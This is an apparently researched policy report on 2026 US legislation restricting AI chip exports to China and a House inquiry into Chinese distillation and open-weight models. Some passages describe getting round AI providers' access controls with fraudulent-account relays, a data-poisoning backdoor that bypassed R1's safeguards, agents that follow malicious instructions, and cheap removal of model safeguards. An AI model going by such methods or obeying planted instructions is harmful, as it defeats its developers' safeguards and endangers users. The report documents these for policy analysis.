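Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. FDD Action's comparison with 1976 also leaves out a change in the law. The original arms-sales law let Congress block a sale without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of power in 1983. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the weaker procedure that replaced it.

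The December text, the U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have helped a little by borrowing the arms-sales rules that limit Senate debate, letting a simple majority pass a resolution. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) includes the 30-day wait and the certifications but no joint resolution. Three Republicans, including Banks, and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, sponsored the Senate bill.

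The certifications may restrain Commerce more than a resolution would. An official would find it hard to certify that a company on the Pentagon's list has no military ties. No court or outside body checks the certification, but a committee that holds the supporting analysis can call the official to explain it. Officials will have more reason to fear such questioning once Democrats run the committees.

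The outright ban takes the most power from the president, since at first he would need a new law to get around it. The June text bans Blackwell-class chips indefinitely, but it lets Commerce redefine which chips count, and so allow the sales, starting 24 months after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The "two years" in news reports is this waiting period, not an end date for the ban. An interagency committee must approve the change by majority vote, and the change must not harm national security.

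The ban also covers any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more. This stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to score just under 21,000, the way it designed the H20 to comply with earlier controls.

The act would end all existing licences on the day it became law. Commerce would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasts.

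### Tools, tracking and rented chips

Four other bills deal with ways around a ban on sales.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. China can replace Nvidia's products only if its factories can make advanced chips, which requires equipment from a few foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. When American controls are stricter than Dutch or Japanese ones, American toolmakers lose the sale and China may still get the machine. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered the text the committee took up in April 2026, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It opens with the view that AI is transforming military affairs and the balance of power.

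Under the act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments to align their controls. If that failed, the administration would apply American rules to the foreign companies, which it could do because their machines rely on American technology. A Senate bill on the same subject names Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and three other Chinese companies as targets. An earlier version would have barred companies like ASML from repairing machines already in China. Eastland reports that the version in the defence package allows these repairs with American permission, a small win for the toolmakers. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

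The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. A version that the U.S. House (2025) printed for the previous defence bill would have required a security mechanism on advanced chips within a year. Its supporters argued that better detection of smuggling would let Commerce relax other controls and speed up shipments to friendly countries. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a slower version in June 2026. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require Commerce to first assess which mechanisms could work. In December, Eastland described the act as directing Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

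A smaller bill, Senator Mike Rounds's Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would encourage people inside companies to report chip diversion by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers (text reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026).

The Remote Access Security Act addresses rented chips. A Chinese company that uses a data centre in Malaysia over the internet receives no chip, and export law mainly covers goods and technology that cross a border. The act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2026), the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden had tried to add it to the Senate's defence bill. The House has passed it separately, but it isn't among the three bills that leaders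 agreed to put in the fiscal 2027 package. That package does include provisions on overseas data centres, which McCormick backed and which are now part of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### Into the defence bill before the scandal

By mid-July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts were all in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes supported by the bill's floor managers. *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, called this a big win for China hawks and said the new text shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. It also noted strong opposition from the technology industry and said the administration had taken no public position.

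In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), published by his office, Sen. Jim Banks justified his bill by saying that the winner of the AI race would determine "the future of global military superiority". He also presented the bill as a way to write Trump's existing restrictions into law, which let Republicans support it without appearing to oppose the president.

The three bills were still far from passage. Democrats refused to open debate on the defence bill that week because of its cost and the war with Iran. Kasanmascheff reports that the House passed its own version without comparable chip provisions. Like the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, the three bills had support in the Senate but still faced a private negotiation.

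### Megaspeed and a month of disclosures

On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

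Jensen Huang acknowledged the affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its members. He says he does not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegations unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

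The Commerce Department acted first, when its Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on overseas data centres on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H200 chips.

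The rule attaches the licence to the chip and its destination, so Commerce did not have to wait for the Remote Access Security Act. It can also apply to chips already installed, because a data centre that later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold needs permission. Officials count computing power across linked sites and look at a customer's ultimate parent company. If a customer refuses to say whom it serves, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), existing operators have 90 days to comply.

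Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Commerce chose these countries because it saw a high risk of diversion. A Chinese company could apparently stay under the threshold by renting several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Scattered chips are much less useful for training one large model, but they are adequate for running a finished one.

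The rule requires permission for the service but does not ban it. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how often they grant permission.

Three days after the release, Mast's committee published licensing records for direct sales, showing that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and that Commerce had approved 879,868, about a quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists some of the buyers. Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent, and AMD had approval to sell a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary.

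Four of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together about 31 per cent of the total. Alibaba's chips alone had about 100 times the computing power that triggers the new data-centre rule.

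However, the number of chips approved is a poor measure of the number delivered. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Reuters had found no H200 deliveries by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says its licences carried strict conditions and that it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The records therefore show what Commerce was willing to allow, but are much weaker evidence of how far the sales strengthened China.

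### Huang before the Senate Banking Committee

Huang testified on 3 December for about three hours. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, opened by saying that national security had been jeopardized and that losing the AI race was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott wanted to permanently block advanced chips from going to China.

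Warren said the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits at the expense of security and why the government had let him. She said he had sworn there was no evidence of smuggling, and she accused him of lying about it. She also said the administration had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. If she took that number from Mast's records, she counted approvals as sales and AMD's chips as Nvidia's, though she may have meant earlier sales of weaker chips.

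The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* reports that Huang acknowledged to senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He spoke of "leakages" along a complicated supply chain, but did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. He had learned of a federal investigation into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in the summer of 2025, while the affair was ongoing. He also said he had held a security clearance and had not disclosed the relationship because his lawyers told him he did not have to. Many senators did not believe he was unaware of the spying allegation.

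Banks asked about the GAIN AI Act after Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. A year earlier, Huang had told reporters the act was "detrimental" to the United States. He told Banks he did not recall the comment and did not know the details of the bill.

Both sides of the argument over controls can use the admission. Supporters can cite the smuggling as a reason to track chips and punish those who divert them. Opponents can argue that the controls already fail to stop smuggling, so stricter ones would reduce American companies' legal sales while illegal sales continued. The strength of either argument depends on how many chips get through, and Huang gave no figure.

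### Where the fiscal 2027 defence act stands

Scott approved including the three bills shortly before the hearing began. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, that Scott was the last legislator whose consent was needed, and that the bills had changed little.

As of 5 December the bills were not law, because the text of the final package was still unpublished and neither house had voted on it. The White House could still lobby for changes at this stage, which is when Nvidia and its allies defeated the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The wider bill also faced other disputes after the election. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named total defence spending as the hardest, followed by possible new military action against Iran.

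Until the text appears, it is unclear whether it will give Congress a special power to block individual licences. The Senate's defence amendment contained the outright ban, but Kasanmascheff describes the blocking power as part of a separate House bill. If negotiators kept to the Senate's approach, Congress would get the ban, the 30-day notice and the certifications, but no special way to stop a sale.

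### The denial argument and its critics

The denial argument for the bills depends on China being unable to make enough advanced chips. Chinese companies' requests for 3.4 million chips support this, since they would have had less reason to seek so many foreign chips if domestic ones were plentiful. The 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba alone fall within Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

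Warren has added an economic argument. In a statement published by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), she said that China uses American technology, copies it and then puts American companies out of business. This argument would justify keeping chips from China even if its military never used them.

**Dependence.** Huang has long said that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. The security version of his argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips write software for those chips and so remain dependent on American technology. Supporters of the bills reply that Beijing would buy the chips and still develop its own. Congress has not settled the question, and the AI OVERWATCH Act orders the administration to determine whether access to American chips would lead China to cut back its own chip programme. The bill's ban on Blackwell-class chips takes effect whatever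 the study finds.

One objection to a ban on Nvidia is that it gives Huawei a protected home market, and with it money and customers to improve its products. The reply is that Huawei is already limited more by factory capacity than by demand. If it can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's absence adds little to its income. The MATCH Act is meant to keep that capacity limited. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed demand encourages investment in new factories and in Chinese-made tools to equip them. The Senate bill on equipment treats companies that make such tools in hostile countries as critical to those countries' efforts to get around export controls.

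In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list through that year's defence authorization act, after allegations that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Even sales to allies then required a weapons export licence. European companies began to sell satellites without American parts, American makers lost market share, and Congress relaxed the rule in the defence act for fiscal 2013. How much of the loss the rule caused is disputed, since demand for satellites also fell in those years.

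The satellite comparison fits some of the bills better than others. The AI OVERWATCH Act targets sales to a few hostile countries and would ease some exports to other countries by letting approved American companies install chips in many of them without the usual licences. No foreign company outside China yet offers a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips. The MATCH Act is closer to the satellite case because it would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese companies, giving them a reason to design American parts out of their machines. The new data-centre rule creates the same risk on a smaller scale.

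After the scandal broke, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged members of Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming American chipmakers (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

Nvidia and other members of an industry group had said that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show auditors where its processors are. That undercuts the claim that tracking might be impossible, but it doesn't prove that tracking will stop smugglers, who can remove the software or keep chips offline. The timing check described earlier is harder to fake but still requires the chip to respond.

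### What moved the bills

The bills made most of their progress on the security argument, before the scandal. The 42 votes in committee came nine months before the Times report, and the three bills were in the Senate manager's amendment more than three months before it. The security argument also determines how the AI OVERWATCH Act works, because officials must certify that a buyer does not help China's military. The GAIN AI Act ranked customers without regard to what a Chinese buyer would do with the chips.

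The change from a supply measure to an arms-sale measure may have won over some members, but comparing the votes cannot show whether it did. Senators approved the GAIN AI Act as part of a much larger bill, while the 42 to 2 vote took place in a House committee. Trump also approved H200 sales between the two measures, which gave members a specific sale to oppose.

The scandal probably mattered most in the final negotiation. Nvidia had won at that stage in 2025 with White House help. In November 2026 its board was investigating its chief executive, and sponsors of all three bills issued statements urging negotiators to keep them in the package. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, promised to work for the chip provisions. Even the White House, which did not endorse the bills, added its own language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. But the election had just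 given Democrats both houses, so it is hard to separate the scandal's effect from the election's.

The same uncertainty surrounds the Commerce rule. Lawyers had long expected it, so officials had probably started work before the Times report. But it appeared four days after Huang's resignation, and the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to diverted chips and the prospect of close scrutiny from Congress.

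The loss-of-control argument played almost no part in the debate over chip exports. None of the certifications in the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns a buyer's ability to control the systems it trains, and the act requires a strategy "to win the artificial intelligence race". Warren came closest to raising the issue in her opening statement on 3 December, when she called for limits on AI development. She then set the subject aside, saying that people who disagreed about AI regulation could still agree to keep American chips from the Chinese military.

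Someone worried mainly about AI escaping human control could still support the bills, since they might leave fewer developers able to build the most powerful systems. But the bills would do little to reduce the world's computing power. Demand for advanced chips is high, and the act's supporters expect the chips China cannot buy to go to American companies, which already lead in building such systems.

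## The inquiry into Chinese AI models and copied American ones

The chip bills, which are meant to keep hardware out of China, would not stop a Chinese developer from learning from an American model over the internet, or an American company from building its products on a Chinese model. In 2026 House committees pursued two linked charges, that Chinese developers copy American models by distillation and that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen who led the inquiry argued that the copying makes Chinese models good and cheap enough for American companies to want them.

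### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The developer sends the large model many questions and trains the small model to give similar answers. This does not require the large model's weights, the numbers set during its training, so it also works on a competitor's model. The House committees accepted that distillation can be legitimate, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, but objected to developers who use false accounts, get around access controls or break an American company's terms of service.

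The leading American developers do not offer their models in China. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which explains how Chinese developers reach them anyway. In outline, it works like this:

1. An operator obtains many accounts with an American company, using false or borrowed identities. One Chinese service appears to use accounts linked to American universities.
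2. "Relay" software takes the Chinese developer's questions, sends each through one of these accounts and returns the answer. Programmers have copied two free programs of this kind about 11,000 times.
3. When the American company closes an account, the relay switches to another.
4. The developer filters the answers and trains its own model on them.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce, so a single account might not look suspicious. Stricter checks would put off honest customers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

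Members did not always hear an accurate account of distillation. In June, Moolenaar asked David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, about news that Alibaba had distilled Anthropic's models. Shedd replied that Chinese companies take the data in expensive American models and simplify it. A distiller sees only the model's answers, not its training data or weights, so better security on a laboratory's servers does not stop someone who is using the product as a customer.

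### How much ability the copies carry

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported distillation campaigns, although Google's reports were not limited to China. OpenAI also told the committee that the reasoning and phrasing in R1's answers, a DeepSeek model, were consistent with those of OpenAI's own models.

It is much less clear how much the copying helped. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, told the committee that this was hard to estimate. V3, the model underlying R1, often identifies itself as ChatGPT, and he took this as a sign of large-scale copying. But he also thought DeepSeek's first efforts had produced only a few thousand samples. V3 could have learned to call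 itself ChatGPT from the public internet, which is full of text that ChatGPT wrote.

A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Only the Chinese developer has the data to do this, and it has no reason to publish the result.

Mahmood also argued that the steady gap between Chinese and American models pointed to copying. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. He thought independent research would be very unlikely to keep the gap so steady, while copying would, because a copier can follow closely but cannot easily overtake. However, the gap could also stay steady for other reasons. Developers in both countries read the same research, and export controls hold back Chinese developers year after year.

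Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told the same hearing that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He said Chinese laboratories had made real innovations that American researchers recognized, and attributed their progress to efficiency, smuggled chips, rented foreign computing power and distillation. Blocking distillation would widen the American lead considerably if Mahmood is right, but if Chan is right it would help while leaving the competition mostly unchanged.

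### The hearing of 16 April 2026

The Select Committee titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood, Chan and the third witness, Dmitri Alperovitch, all regarded distillation as a serious problem, but not the whole problem.

Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, said that everything "comes down to compute", and did not think talent, data or money was holding China back. He wanted no export licences granted for advanced chips to China. His fourth recommendation, on distillation, was for the FBI to work with AI and cloud companies to find, shut down and prosecute those behind the fake accounts. He considered the matter urgent because he thought the first country to reach recursive self-improvement might gain a lead that its rival could never close.

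Mahmood was more worried about theft of the weights, which would give the thief a model's full abilities at once. He also feared sabotage. In 2025 a Western researcher planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the researcher could then use a backdoor to bypass R1's safeguards. Mahmood asked what China's intelligence services, with far more money and with people inside the companies, could do to American models.

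His remedies would put new duties on American companies. He suggested that Congress protect employees who report security weaknesses and let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large AI developers, including those with no military contracts. He also proposed $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had received $30 million in total since 2023. He was a witness from the president's side, and he used China as a reason for rules, whereas opponents of AI safety laws often say that rules would help China win.

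Chan wanted export controls to be selective and thought the government should put most of its effort elsewhere. He named three American weaknesses: electricity, open models, and computing power for university researchers. Of the three witnesses, only Chan proposed cooperation with China in his written testimony. An attacker can split a task between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees all of it. Chan therefore suggested common safety protocols and a channel for sharing suspicious patterns of use. He expected low trust to make this difficult.

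Ro Khanna, who had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether distillation was the most significant way China could illicitly acquire advanced models. According to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), Chan called it a major issue but ranked access to computing power alongside it. Mahmood pointed to the models' weights. Alperovitch said AI researchers consistently gave him two explanations for China's rapid progress, distillation and access to American chips.

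Chairman Moolenaar gave theft more weight. *In Hearing Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, an account by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a manufacturers' lobby group, reports that he said Chinese companies buy what they legally can and steal the rest. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) nevertheless began with smuggled chips. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, called the weaknesses in the domestic chip supply chain "staggering".

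Democrats agreed about the theft and raised other concerns. Greg Stanton of Arizona asked about chip packaging, an industry in his district, and Shontel Brown of Ohio asked about union jobs. Jill Tokuda, who had made the loss-of-control argument most fully in June 2025, now worried about China having "no guardrails" and the United States giving up its role in the international bodies that oversee AI. Khanna asked whether good AI regulation was necessary for national security, and Chan said smart regulation was very important.

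André Carson of Indiana, who had not spoken of a race in June 2025, now called the competition a defining one. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, he supported prosecuting companies that steal, but argued that China wants American technology because it is better, and that the administration was putting that lead at risk. He cited a $100,000 fee on visas that AI researchers often use, cuts to university grants, and a contract dispute in which he said the Pentagon was trying to put Anthropic out of business.

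The following week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The bill would set up a process for the government to deter the copying of American AI models. It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence act.

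The Select Committee wanted to go further and treat distillation of this kind as industrial espionage. Its April report proposes three tests, any one of which would be enough: bypassing access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training a competing model. Under the third, a company's contract would determine what counts as a controlled transfer of technology. The wording does not mention China, so the test would also cover an American start-up that trained on a rival's answers.

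### Spies at the laboratories

On 21 July the House Intelligence Committee, chaired by Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, heard about spying, an older kind of theft. Former officials told members that the intelligence agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and needed to put more resources into protection, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

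The clearest public case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI computing systems. His case shows that an employee can take valuable secrets out of a company, but not how often this happens. Mahmood's claim that foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models is based on what insiders believe.

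The next day, the White House science adviser made a different accusation, saying that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale.

### The seven-month investigation

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into the second charge, dependence. It began on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the chairmen asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the suppliers.

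Moolenaar began by alleging that these choices threatened "critical infrastructure" and that Chinese companies could hand the data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to Beijing. The concern about data is reasonable if a company sends its data to a service in China, but if it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives no data.

By July the chairmen were more careful. In a letter to the food delivery company DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee, they accepted that firms had practical reasons to choose Chinese models and asked for safeguards suited to the risk. They also said America needed better open-weight models of its own.

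The two chairmen published their findings on 20 November. According to the joint report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, investigators reviewed documents from the three companies, received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed roundtables with officials, industry and academics. Three well-known users cannot represent the whole economy, and the American developers consulted have models that compete with the Chinese ones. But the companies supplied internal records that outsiders could not have obtained.

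The first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used but hard to track. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives the main figure, which comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warned that this figure might drastically understate total use, because it misses companies that run models on their own machines. It could also overstate total use, since developers who compare models are more likely to use such a service than large companies with OpenAI contracts.

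According to the second finding, demand for Chinese models comes from their low price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which suppliers charge. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, told the committees that closed models gave it limited flexibility. The chairmen did not estimate what it costs a company to run an open model itself, so Airbnb or DoorDash could be saving much less than the 30-fold price difference suggests.

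The third finding attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. The chairmen cited federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. This evidence supports the claim that copying took place, but "much" goes beyond what Mahmood was willing to estimate in April. The finding also blames American data-labelling companies for selling training data to Chinese developers, which is separate from distillation and presumably easier to regulate.

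In the fourth, the chairmen call open release a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China. They have some direct evidence of intent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds help developers bear heavy losses, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* instead describes a wide range of Chinese developers with different commercial strategies, whose long-term prospects are uncertain. Both accounts can be true, because a government can have its own reasons to encourage what companies do to win customers.

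The evidence for the fifth finding, on security, is the most mixed. The chairmen wrote that risks are growing and that ordinary tests may miss them. Uren called this part "a bit handwavy", because AI systems from any country can have hidden flaws. But the evidence is stronger than this objection suggests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, cites the figure in its own assessment of Chinese developers (CNAS 2026). A company that lets such an agent read its email is at risk even if nobody in China intends harm.

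The chairmen's most alarming examples concern cyberattacks. An American developer reported in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. In South Korea, hackers broke into several large financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to fear what criminals do with open models, but a rule about which models American companies may use would not stop them.

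### Is it Huawei again?

The chairmen opened by comparing Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen saw the same pattern in DJI's drones and feared that it would repeat with AI.

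| | Huawei network equipment | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | On towers and in exchanges | A file on the user's own or rented servers |
| Maker's access after delivery | Often continues through maintenance and updates | None, if the user runs it offline |
| If the maker withdraws | Parts and updates dry up | Existing copies keep working, without improvements |
| Replacing it | Years of physical work | From a quick change of settings to months of retraining |
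| Finding it | Inspectors can see it | Difficult once someone has modified and renamed it |

On the first four rows of the table, a model is a less dangerous purchase than Huawei equipment. The chairmen estimated that replacing a model can take months, compared with years for Huawei's equipment. Beijing could hold back new versions but could not switch off the copies Americans already have. A company that buys access to a model from a service in China is in a weaker position, closer to that of a carrier that depends on Huawei for maintenance.

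The last row supports the chairmen. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released its Composer 2 model in March and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, so Cursor's customers could not have known at first that they were using a model of Chinese origin. The USCC counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Just Security judged that the spread of open models is far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

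The comparison also holds for price. Rural carriers chose Huawei because the alternatives cost more, and American companies give the same reason for choosing Chinese models. Meta, Nvidia and others have published American open-weight models, but Uren thinks they are not as good. A company can replace a Chinese model quickly, but it is likely to delay if the change would leave it worse off.

The case of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, shows that a company can move away from Chinese models without a ban. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which had bought Cursor in August, also had a commercial reason because it makes a competing family of models, Grok.

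### The recommendations and the No Adversarial AI Act

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main restrictions among the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. They would not cover ordinary consumer uses, such as Airbnb's. According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), the White House and Congress had considered broader proposals in July to ban or severely limit such models, and technology companies had resisted them.

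The chairmen also wanted a national programme for American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing, buy the resulting models, and help developers get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren thought this the best idea in the report, but noted that it amounts to legal distillation within the United States and that OpenAI and Anthropic would hate it. The proposal is evidence that the chairmen were not simply following the wishes of the large American developers, who had supplied much of the case against Chinese distillation. However, Moolenaar's April report would count breaking a company's ban on training rival models as industrial espionage, so an American open-weight developer would need Congress to override such bans or the companies to waive them.

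Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would do part of what the 2026 report recommends. It would require a federal procurement council to keep a public list of AI made by foreign adversaries, and forbid agencies to buy or use anything on it except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get its AI removed from the list by proving that no adversary controls the company.

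Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026, and the chairmen were still asking for a federal ban in November. A narrower Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, had already excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. A list of suppliers is simple to apply to DeepSeek's own products but harder to apply to a product like Composer 2, which an American company built from a Chinese base model. The chairmen address this problem in a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running".

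### Cost, openness and suspicion

The strongest practical objection to wider restrictions is cost. Technology executives such as Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase have said publicly that they save money with Chinese models, according to Slashdot. A ban would raise costs most for start-ups, which have less money to spend on closed models or on training their own. DoorDash showed the committees another way to manage the risk. The company treats a Chinese model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the files for tampering and uses several layers of safeguards.

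In August Microsoft (2026) made a broader case for open models in an open letter, which compared them to open-source software, a shared base on which American companies, scientists and the armed forces had all built. Microsoft argued that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one frontier model. Researchers also benefit, since they can examine and modify an open model in ways that a closed service does not permit. The letter supports American open models but does little to defend Chinese ones. CNAS (2026) argued the same month that the spread of Chinese models among American firms was displacing American open-source developers. Federal support for open models at home addresses both concerns, which may be why Chan, Uren and the two Republican chairmen all favour some version of it.

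Another objection is to the way Congress talks about espionage. *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the transcript of a House Select Committee on China hearing on 25 June, records testimony from John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice. He accepted that the Chinese government was a real threat, but said that the Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 and since discontinued, had shifted its focus from people acting for Beijing to scientists with any connection to China. Most cases, he said, involved errors on disclosure forms rather than espionage charges. He warned that suspicion drives away researchers the United States needs.

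Khanna confronted another witness, Michael Lucci of the group State Armor, over his post calling for stripping citizenship from 1.5 million people born in an American territory and raised in China. Khanna called him a racist. Lucci replied that his wife and children were of Chinese descent and that he meant people with almost no tie to the United States. Several Republicans defended him. Moolenaar had agreed with Khanna earlier that the committee must distinguish Chinese Americans from the Chinese government.

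Mahmood told the April hearing that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in American institutions had taken their first degree in China. He said most were probably Chinese nationals and that Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services, leaving them "little choice". Carson cited the same figure that day as a reason to welcome immigrants, and Khanna did so again in June. The figure does not measure how many of these researchers have passed on secrets, and the existence of the law does not show what any of them would do.

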